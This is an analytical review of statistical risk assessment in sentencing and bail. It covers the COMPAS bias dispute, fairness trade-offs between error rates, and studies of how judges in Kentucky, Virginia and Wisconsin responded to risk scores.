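Sentencing people by statistical risk conflicts with the principle of desert, which holds that punishment should be proportionate to the offender's blame. Youth and poverty raise a risk score because they are statistically associated with reoffending, but neither makes an offence more blameworthy, and many people think that youth makes it less so. A court that lengthens sentences according to risk will therefore punish some people more harshly for facts that do not add to their guilt. Starr (2013) argues in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* that basing sentences on tools that use demographic and socioeconomic variables is bad policy and violates the US Constitution's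 guarantee of equal protection. The sentencing scholar Michael Tonry has made the moral objection to such sentencing for decades.

The objection applies to some tools more than others. The LSI-R and OXREC both include questions about work, so poverty enters their scores directly. The PSA uses only age, charges and record, but Harcourt's criticism still applies to it. He argues that predicted risk has largely come to mean prior criminal history, and that criminal history serves as a proxy for race.

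Starr adds that the tools estimate only how likely a person is to reoffend, while a court choosing between two sentences needs to know how each would affect the person's later behaviour. If a man has a 60% chance of another arrest whether he serves one year or three, the longer sentence would only postpone the risk.

Slobogin, like Monahan and Skeem, defends a compromise in which what an offender deserves sets the limits of a sentence and risk helps determine the sentence within them. Suppose that a burglary deserves between one and three years in prison. A judge could give one year to a low-risk burglar and three to a high-risk one, and neither would receive more than he deserved. The American Law Institute also endorsed considering risk when it revised the sentencing provisions of its Model Penal Code, a template for state laws, in 2017.

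Whether this compromise answers the objection depends on how precisely desert fixes a sentence. If a burglar deserves about two years and no other term, the high-risk burglar serves a year he does not deserve, perhaps because he is 19 and out of work. If desert only rules out sentences that are plainly too harsh or too lenient, he cannot complain that his sentence is undeserved, though he may still resent serving three times as long as someone equally guilty. The compromise also offers little protection where the limits are wide. Under a law that allows anything from one to twenty years, risk could determine nearly the whole sentence.

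Virginia's worksheet is easier to defend, because the state uses it to divert low-risk people from prison rather than to lengthen anyone's sentence. However, a young, unemployed offender is less likely to qualify. Missing a chance of leniency is a weaker grievance than an extra year in prison, but it is a real one if he goes to prison and an older man convicted of the same offence does not.

Defenders also point out that judges already predict reoffending. American judges did so openly until the mid-1970s, when many states began to base sentences on blame, and a judge with discretion can still act on a private forecast. A published scale at least shows which facts count and how much. Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, questions the implication that a tool merely helps judges do better what they already do. An unaided judge can treat youth both as a sign of risk and as a reason for mercy,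 and judges in Virginia have been lenient to young defendants despite their scores. The score counts youth only against defendants, so a judge who followed it alone would be applying a different idea of justice, even if its forecast was better than the judge's own.

In *Against Prevention?* (online 2018), Yoav Sapir agrees with Harcourt's criticism of prediction in sentencing and thinks it should extend to locking people up to prevent crimes they have not committed. The compromise of letting risk set a sentence within the range a person deserves does not help outside sentencing. A defendant awaiting trial has not been found guilty, so he does not yet deserve any punishment, and there is no range within which risk could set his time in jail. The same is true of a parent whom a hotline worker refers for investigation, or an immigrant detained while a case is pending. To justify coercing them,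 the state has to argue that preventing harm is worth the burden on people who may have done nothing wrong, which is harder to argue for months in a cell than for a text reminder.

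## How can a risk score make coercion look neutral?

When a judge jails a defendant because he scored 9 out of 10 on a risk assessment, anyone who objects has to dispute a calculation rather than the judge's opinion that he seems dangerous. Critics make two separate complaints about this. One is that the calculation contains value choices that its users do not see. The other is that officials use the number's apparent objectivity to justify coercion that they themselves would otherwise have to defend. Either could be true without the other. A tool may contain many hidden choices even if nobody finds its scores persuasive, and a judge could use a PSA score to avoid defending a decision even though the tool's weights are public.

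### The choices inside a score

*Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017) traces how developers build sentencing tools, from choosing the data to setting the final risk categories. These developers include private companies, state sentencing commissions, universities and foundations. Eaglin, a law professor, argues that they have to make judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment, and that they currently do so without law to guide them.

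Developers of a risk score have to decide which event it predicts. According to the developer's guide, the COMPAS recidivism score predicts a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, tested the score in Broward County, Florida, against arrests for a full range of crimes, including misdemeanors such as driving with an expired licence. Police arrested 61% of the people whom COMPAS had rated likely to reoffend. Its predictions of violent crime were correct only 20% of the time. A judge who takes a "high risk" recidivism score to mean that an assault is likely has misread it, because the score counts a licence offence the same as an assault.

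The designers of a risk score also have to choose which records will stand for the event it predicts. Most tools use arrests, although *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates will be 20% and 10%. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will then rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they offend no more often.

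Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2018) that if we cannot measure a risk without racial distortion, that risk cannot justify coercion by the state. Where we can measure it reliably, she argues, officials should respond with support rather than restraint whenever possible. Her rule would exclude some scores and allow others, depending on how closely the records for each kind of offence reflect actual behaviour.

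The factors used in risk scores vary widely between courts. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, compared the tools of four large US criminal courts. All four used age, charges and criminal record. Three also used education or employment, two used home and family life, and one used the defendant's attitudes. A defendant could therefore get a worse score for being unemployed in three of these courts but not in the fourth.

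Leaving a factor out of a risk score is also a choice. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. The same label overstated women's risk relative to men's. The developer offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. To make "high risk" mean the same thing for both sexes, a county has to treat men and women differently.

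The cut-offs between risk categories depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that failing to flag someone who reoffends is *k* times as bad as flagging someone who does not. If a person's risk is *p*, flagging them makes sense when *k* × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15. A *k* of 2.6 puts the cut-off at about 28%, and a *k* of 15 puts it at about 6%, so someone with a 20% risk would be flagged only at the higher value of *k*.

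How well these choices are hidden depends partly on what the user sees. Northpointe (now Equivant) kept COMPAS's calculations secret. A judge who sees only the word "high" has less information than one in Tuolumne County, which prints a success rate beside each score. Even a printed rate leaves out the reasons for the recommendation attached to it.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over hidden values began with ProPublica's investigation. Its reporters obtained the scores of everyone COMPAS had assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court and jail records to find out whom the police had arrested again. For the main comparison they used 7,214 people whom they believed they could follow for two years, and they counted a medium or high score (5 to 10) as a flag. These are ProPublica's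 counts for black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, among all defendants | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

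ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe based its defence on the last row. It argued that a flag was about equally reliable for both races, so a judge had no reason to read it differently for a black defendant. The company called the pattern ProPublica had found "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted that a group with more arrests would have more people flagged, but replied that Northpointe's argument left out the defendant's point of view. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's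 perspective and still biased from a defendant's.

ProPublica and Northpointe were calculating shares of different groups of people. COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants who were not arrested again, but ProPublica's answer to Northpointe confused the two measures and gave 45% as the share of black "higher risk" defendants who were misclassified. Of the black defendants COMPAS flagged, 37% were not arrested again, compared with 41% of the white defendants it flagged.

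Raising the cut-off for a flag above a score of 5, which critics considered too low, widened the relative racial gap in wrongful flags. When ProPublica counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged.

A more serious mistake is that ProPublica's two-year sample contained too many people who had been arrested again, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces to the sample's screening dates. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But a flag is less reliable than it appeared in the original data. If the error rates stay as they were, the share of flagged people arrested again falls from 61% to roughly 52%.

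### Why both sides could be right

In a hypothetical example, a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 20% will. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend and is correct for 60% of the people it flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 120 |
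| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A judge can trust a flag equally in both groups, but someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not reoffend. This is because group A has more flags, and therefore more wrong ones, and also has fewer people who will not reoffend.

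Chouldechova expresses the relationship in a formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and *p* is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The formula starts from the reoffenders the tool catches, who make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the tool wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives the FPR, the wrongly flagged share of those who will not reoffend. The FPR is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 40%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 10%, for group B.

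If a score's positive predictive value is the same in two groups but the base rate *p* differs, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same. The example keeps the false negative rate equal, so the whole difference appears in the false positive rate. In Broward County, both rates differed.

Equalizing the false positive rates would mean giving up something else. To bring group A's rate down to 10% while keeping flags 60% reliable, the tool could wrongly flag only 50 people. It would then catch only 75 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 300. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in the COMPAS data, where matching the false positive rates in this way would have meant missing around 70% of the black defendants who were arrested again, up from 28%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the reliability of a flag differ between groups, for example by giving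 each group its own cut-off. Even a small difference in reliability leaves much more room to balance the errors. But a court that openly set different cut-offs by race would be using race to decide who counts as high risk.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that are not reduced to a flag. It requires that scores be calibrated within each group and that the average score be the same in both groups, both for people who will reoffend and for people who will not. A method can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates of reoffending.

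The choice between these standards matters most when a score determines a penalty. Suppose a court gave one year to everyone COMPAS rated low and three years to everyone it flagged. Chouldechova's method multiplies the two-year gap by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, black defendants who were never arrested again would get sentences about five months longer, on average, than white defendants who were never arrested again. If a flag instead led to a place in a drug treatment program, the same imbalance would give black defendants more help.

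These calculations take the recorded base rates as given. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that these are rates of arrest, and that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. If arrests exaggerate the difference between groups, making a tool fairer may bring its predictions closer to actual offending even though it looks less accurate when measured against arrests. The objection is sound, but it leaves open how large the exaggeration is.

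Their other main claim is that models such as COMPAS amplify the racial bias in their training data. They describe ProPublica's file as COMPAS's training data, but ProPublica compiled it from public records after COMPAS had scored the defendants in it. Models that researchers train on the file may well amplify its bias, but this cannot show how much COMPAS amplified the bias in the data Northpointe used to build it.

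### Judges without scores

Defenders of risk scores reply that unaided judges produce disparities too. Esthappan cites a finding that in large US urban areas, black felony defendants are over 25% more likely than white ones to be held before trial. That comparison does not by itself prove that judges are biased, since the two groups may face different charges, and the same caution applies to the raw difference in COMPAS scores.

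Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's proof also applies to judges, because it covers any way of assigning risk, including human judgement. Mayson argues that every method of prediction reproduces past inequality, and that algorithms have exposed a problem that judges' forecasts always had. ProPublica could count COMPAS's errors only because the software recorded a score for each defendant. Nobody could have counted the errors of Broward County's judges in the same way, because they do not write down how likely they think each defendant is to be arrested again.

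This is a good argument against replacing scores with intuition, but it doesn't show that scores are neutral. A tool can be less biased than a judge and still depend on a contestable choice about whose errors matter.

### Why exposed officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that the demand for figures in public life comes less from the success of science than from officials' weakness. Officials whom outsiders suspect of favouritism or incompetence cannot rely on their own judgement, as trusted officials can, so they need a procedure that appears to leave no room for either. Porter uses the term "mechanical objectivity" for following fixed rules so that the result does not seem to depend on who applies them. Officials can use such rules to make decisions without appearing to have made them, even if the rules do not produce true answers.

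Porter supports this by comparing professions. French state engineers in the nineteenth century calculated the costs and benefits of public works, but their elite standing let them use discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams against railways, power companies and rival agencies, and that pressure turned cost-benefit analysis into a set of uniform rules. British life insurance actuaries resisted fixed rules in the 1850s, telling a parliamentary committee that a sound company depended on an actuary's skilled judgement.

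Judges have more authority of their own than most officials, but a bail judge often has little information and may have to face voters after releasing a defendant who then hurts someone. If Porter is right, judges are likely to rely on scores most when they feel exposed to blame.

### What judges in four courts said

Between July 2022 and July 2023, the sociologist Esthappan interviewed judges about this in four large urban counties, which he calls Northwest, Midwest, South and West. He spoke to 27 of the 61 judges assigned to pretrial hearings there, for 52 minutes on average. He also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors, and spent 50 hours observing the bond court in Midwest County.

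Many of the judges doubted that the scores were accurate but used them when they were short of time. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, found the score most useful when he had just run into court and had not read the file. Judge Williams paid attention only to very high or very low scores. She worried that her county's tool gave too much weight to unemployment and unfinished schooling, which are more common in some populations than in others.

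Judges also cited the scores in public, opening most of the hearings Esthappan observed with a set statement: "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When judges departed from a score, they usually said they were doing so "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. In another case, she interrupted a public defender who was citing his client's low score and ordered the client detained, saying his high-capacity ammunition magazine mattered more.

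Esthappan concludes that judges selectively cited scores to make punitive sanctions seem legitimate. He attributes this to uneven blame. A judge may end up in the newspaper if a high-scoring defendant they release hurts someone, but faces no political consequences for jailing a low-scoring defendant, since nobody will learn that the defendant would have behaved well. Scores can therefore make it riskier for a judge to be lenient without making it riskier to be harsh.

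The interviews are better evidence that judges use scores selectively than that they use them to justify punishment. The clearest account of using a score's apparent objectivity as cover comes from Judge Hall, who described citing a favourable score to justify leniency when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. Garcia openly set aside a low score to impose detention. The article quotes no judge who describes citing a high score to justify jailing someone. Such cases may be common, since judges have little reason to volunteer them, but the quotations do not establish that.

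Interviews also cannot show that scores changed anyone's decision. Without the scores, Judge Hall might have released the same defendants and given other reasons. Esthappan acknowledges that his study does not systematically measure effects on release and suggests analysing courtroom transcripts. The judges who agreed to talk may differ from the 34 who were not interviewed.

The differences between the counties only partly fit Porter's theory. Judges in the Northwest and Midwest, where bail reform had brought heavy public scrutiny of the courts, appeared more worried about whether the scores were politically legitimate. Officials under scrutiny may want a score to justify their decisions, but it gives them little protection if the public distrusts the score too.

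### Scores that officials disregard

The neutrality thesis needs a more definite prediction, because if both citing a score and ignoring it count as strategic use, nothing a judge does could disprove it. If scores mainly serve to justify coercion, transcripts should show judges citing high scores when they detain people more readily than they cite low scores when they release them. Judges who detain someone with a low score should tend not to mention it. It would count against the thesis if judges cited low scores for release as readily as high scores for detention. It would also count against it if judges regularly announced that they were overruling the score, as Garcia did, because a judge who does that in open court takes personal responsibility for the decision.

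A risk score could help to justify a decision that it did not change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that scores have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that officials often override them. Garrett and Monahan found that decision-makers often use risk tools inconsistently. Esthappan describes earlier research in a southern US county where judges saw risk scores as a way to supervise their work and effectively ignored the scores. Other studies that Esthappan cites found court officers adjusting their answers until a tool gave the result they already thought right. An officer who does this presents a personal opinion as a score, and neither the judge nor the defendant can tell.

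The COMPAS dispute is some evidence against the broader version of the thesis. In *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, Eaglin (2019) argues that risk tools remove race, class and power from debates about sentencing and leave people without the language to resist, which is similar to Simon's claim about protest. Yet the COMPAS scores started a national argument about race, and a Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, took his objection to COMPAS to the state's supreme court. Researchers could test the thesis directly by describing the same detention order to members of the public, mentioning a high risk score to half of them, and asking everyone how fair the order was. If the score made no difference to their answers, it would not be making coercion look neutral, even if judges believed it did.

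## Do judges decide differently when they are given a score?

A judge who releases a low-risk defendant may be deferring to the score, or may have meant to release him anyway. To tell which, researchers need to know what judges would have decided without the score. Studies in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin each estimated this, with very different results.

### Agreement and deference

Suppose a tool assesses 100 defendants, recommending release for 80 of them and detention for the other 20.

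| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Releases, among the 80 the tool would release | 60 | 62 |
| Detentions, among the 20 the tool would detain | 12 | 13 |
| Decisions that match the tool | 72 | 75 |
| All releases | 68 | 69 |

The judge and the tool agreed in 75 of every 100 cases, but they would have agreed in 72 even if the judge had not seen the score. The tool's net effect was therefore three decisions per 100 cases, so the 75% agreement rate alone would overstate its influence. The number of releases barely changed because the judge became more lenient with some defendants and harsher with others, so comparing only release rates would reveal little of the effect.

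In a laboratory, researchers can ask people for a prediction, show them the algorithm's advice and ask again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases. Courts do not make judges commit to a decision before they see the score, so researchers have to compare similar cases with and without a score.

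### Recommending leniency in Kentucky

Kentucky's pretrial officers used to score defendants on a checklist with a maximum of 24 points. Within a day of booking, the officer phoned a judge, who set bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the defendant's risk level but did not give the points. Risk was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. A law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

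The recommendation to release defendants without money bail covered 90% of cases, while judges had been granting such release in 32%. According to Albright, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14 to match what judges were already doing.

She analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. High-risk defendants served as the comparison group, because the law recommended nothing for them. Relative to that group, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. About 15 decisions in every 100 had therefore changed, although judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of these cases. In the invented example, agreement was much higher, but only three decisions in every 100 changed.

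Some of that increase may have come from the predictions. Before the reform, an officer could leave the risk level out of the call, and afterwards the law required judges to consider it. Albright separated the two effects by looking at defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk:

1. After the reform, defendants just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation was one reason. The others were the label "moderate" and the fact that fewer of them had a felony conviction.
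2. Before the reform, the label and the difference in convictions already existed, and the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation (the figures are rounded).
3. If judges had not always heard the label before the reform, some of the 6.2 points would be due to hearing it. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had been using the labels in about 80% of cases.
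4. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the recommendation's effect to 4.6 points at the least.

Since only 16% of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%. The range reflects uncertainty about how often judges used the labels but not sampling error, which is considerable because Albright had less than three months of data from before the reform.

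For her other check, she looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, since a judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low-risk. The share of them given lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In her model, a judge who sets money bail bears some cost if the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail. A judge who asks for no money bears a cost if the defendant misses court or is arrested again, because the public will see a mistake. The judge therefore sets money bail when

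*p* × *B* > *q* × *D*

where *p* is the chance of misconduct, *B* is the blame for it, *q* is the chance that money bail leads to detention, and *D* is the cost to the judge of detaining someone. Say that *q* is one half, *D* is 1 and *B* is 5. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation to be lenient lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, *B* might fall to 4, and the cut-off would rise to 12.5%. Defendants between 10% and 12.5% now avoid money bail, though nobody has changed their mind about how risky they are.

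Albright's results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk. Most Kentucky judges already knew the risk levels, so the reform would otherwise have had almost no effect. The results do not establish that blame explains the effect, since judges may also have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes or found it easier not to give a reason. Her direct evidence on blame is anecdotal, such as judges in New York routinely saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

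The model also assumes that judges who set money bail escape blame entirely. Albright's own example suggests otherwise: a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. But her argument requires only that leniency attract more blame than money bail. A better test would be whether recommendations have a larger effect on judges facing an election soon.

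The effect may not have lasted. Law professor Megan Stevenson, the first to study the reform, reported in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits. Her findings are compatible with Albright's because she evaluated the whole reform, while Albright isolates the effect of the recommendation and follows it for only two years. Albright also measures the bail that judges set, not whether defendants were released. Some people required to pay under the old practice would have paid and gone home, so 15 more lenient decisions do not mean 15 fewer people in jail.

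### Sparing low-risk offenders prison in Virginia

Garrett and Monahan's figures for Virginia do not show how many low-risk people would have got an alternative sentence without the worksheet. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) estimated the worksheet's effect in a working paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) has the same title and main conclusions, but the figures in this account of Virginia come from the working paper and may differ from the published ones.

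Virginia introduced the worksheet statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state had set a goal of diverting 25% of non-violent offenders, so its sentencing commission chose a cut-off that a quarter of offenders would score below. For anyone below the cut-off, the cover sheet has a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score itself is on a later page.

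Judges diverted 44% of the people with a ticked box and 16% of those without one. The gap of 28 points overstates the worksheet's influence, because people with low scores tend to be those whom a judge would spare anyway. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were alike in age, recent convictions and recommended sentence. Those just below were 6 points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. (The 28 and the 6 measure slightly different things, since someone facing prison can count as diverted if he serves a short jail term instead.)

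The 6 points apply only to offenders with scores near the cut-off. To study the others, Stevenson and Doleac estimated what people sentenced before 2002 would have scored. After the worksheet was introduced, sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. The two changes cancelled out, so the state locked up as many non-violent offenders as before. The worksheet could only recommend leniency, but judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher.

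Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people reduced crime, even though it ought to. In their main comparison, the chance of a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. New felony charges over five or seven years fell slightly, but sentences in that sample had grown by about 4%, so offenders may simply have spent more time locked up.

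One reason may be that judges did not want to jail young people. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, more than the nine points for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult. But judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and recommended sentence. The worksheet still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the worksheet, it would have risen by 15 percentage points.

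These judges were probably showing mercy rather than misjudging risk. The same distinction affects how to interpret Kleinberg and colleagues' estimate of how much crime an algorithm could prevent. If bail judges are reluctant to jail teenagers they know to be risky, some of their apparent prediction errors are deliberate.

Another possible reason is that reoffending is hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac report that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who was convicted again (an R² below 0.03). A low R² is normal for an uncommon yes-or-no event and does not by itself mean the predictions are useless. If half of a group had a 10% chance of reconviction and the other half had a 20% chance, a tool that sorted everyone into the correct half would have an R² of only about 0.02, even though the second half was twice as likely to be reconvicted.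 Virginia's score did sort many people by risk, but it is less clear whether it gave judges any information they could not already see in the file.

Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the gap between black and white defendants' sentences, although they could not rule out an increase of up to about 12% in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. In the half of courts where the worksheet seemed to have the most influence, black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges there were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. The result for these courts is exploratory because it depends on a rough estimate of how each judge responded to the cut-off.

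Prosecutors also shaped these decisions. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors, who can see the worksheet during negotiations, often agree on the sentence in advance. About 30% of the offenders who appeared eligible had no score, in part because court staff were less likely to complete a worksheet when the parties had already settled the sentence. As in Kentucky, the tool seemed to lose influence over the years.

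Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders can only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the maximum recommended sentence for people with high scores. Offenders just above its first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But after the state introduced the tool, the average sentence for rape fell by about 24%, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points.

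Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from political blame, which they call the "Willie Horton hypothesis" after an offender who featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. Several judges told them about the same uneven blame that Esthappan describes. This explanation is close to Albright's account of Kentucky, except that here judges treated the absence of a warning as advice to be lenient. The tool only ranks offenders against each other and gives no reoffending rates, which makes it less likely that judges had instead learned that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. The number of cases is small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

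### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers had to reconstruct what would have happened without the tool in Kentucky and Virginia, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined which cases the judge would see with a PSA. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered cases in the order they came in, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's age and record for even-numbered cases, and no PSA for odd-numbered ones. Prosecutors could not see the case numbers in advance, so they could not steer a case into one group.

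The trial enrolled cases from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases enrolled. In most of them, the judge imposed a signature bond, which means that the defendant promises to return and pays nothing. The percentages here follow from the counts that Imai and colleagues published:

| | No PSA (943 cases) | PSA (948 cases) |
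|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Small cash bond | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Large cash bond (above about $1,000) | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns are almost the same. By a standard calculation from these counts, the PSA could have raised or lowered the share of signature bonds by up to about 4 points without the trial detecting it. That rules out a shift towards leniency as large as Kentucky's.

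However, similar totals can hide changes in individual cases, as in the invented example. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when able to see it (plausible range about 2 to nearly 10). Since the share of signature bonds stayed the same, the PSA probably moved about three cases in every 100 towards a signature bond and about three towards cash. The PSA therefore affected some decisions, but far fewer than the 70% agreement might suggest.

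To tell whether the changed decisions were better, researchers would ideally count unnecessary cash bonds, meaning those imposed on people who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. The selective labels problem makes that impossible, but they can work out how much the number differs between the two groups. Suppose that in each group, 70 out of 100 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and that the judge gives one to 55 of those 70 without the PSA and to 57 with it. Unnecessary cash bonds then fall by two, from 15 to 13. The difference would still be two if the true figure were 75 instead of 70, as long as it was the same in both groups, and random assignment makes the groups very nearly the same.

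Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in unnecessary cash bonds, in signature bonds followed by new criminal activity, or in the two combined. The same was true when they considered men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately. They also looked for the kinds of cases in which the PSA would help. Showing it to the judge only for defendants with high scores on all three scales would have prevented about one mistake in every 100 cases.

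Imai and colleagues found hints that the PSA affected decisions differently for women and men. The share of women given signature bonds was 79% without the PSA and 84% with it, while for men it fell from 74% to 72%. The PSA does not use sex, so a man and a woman with the same record get the same score, but judges may have read that score differently depending on the defendant's sex. With only 400 women in the data, the difference could easily be chance, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

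The earlier finding that following the PSA every time would mean more unnecessary cash bonds also comes from this trial. Because the court never let the PSA decide a case alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for its results, but the finding holds even at the end of the range most favourable to the PSA. Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bond is. If it is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new offence, the judge's decisions were better than following the PSA every time. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is at least 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Those estimates make the unnecessary cash bond the less serious error, so they fall below the ratio.

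Ben-Michael and colleagues do not say how many judges took part in the trial. They write that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the PSA, but elsewhere they refer to "judges." If there was only one, all 1,891 cases show only how that person responded, and a judge who was less experienced or more worried about elections might respond differently.

The trial may also underestimate the PSA's effect because the same person decided both groups of cases. A judge who reads hundreds of PSA reports may learn to look for pending charges and missed hearings, and then do so in the odd-numbered cases, which have no report. That would make decisions in the two groups more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that this did not happen. They used only each defendant's first case in the study to make the assumption more plausible, but a judge can still learn from one defendant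 to the next. Assigning the PSA to some judges and not to others would avoid the problem, but it would need many judges.

The printout also combined a prediction with a recommendation. If the prediction improved the judge's decisions and an overly harsh recommendation worsened them, the trial would show little effect from either.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies of what happened when officials began to use risk tools. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the pooled odds ratio was 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, where 1 would mean no effect. If half of all offenders went to prison before, an odds ratio of 0.63 would bring that down to 39%. A reoffending rate of 30% would fall to 27%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small, though the drop in incarceration in this example is 11 percentage points.

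The quality of the studies is a better reason for caution. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the strength of the evidence as low. States often introduce risk tools as part of larger reforms, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of the other changes. Kentucky's law had about 110 sections. One required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, and Albright had to drop those cases before estimating anything about bail.

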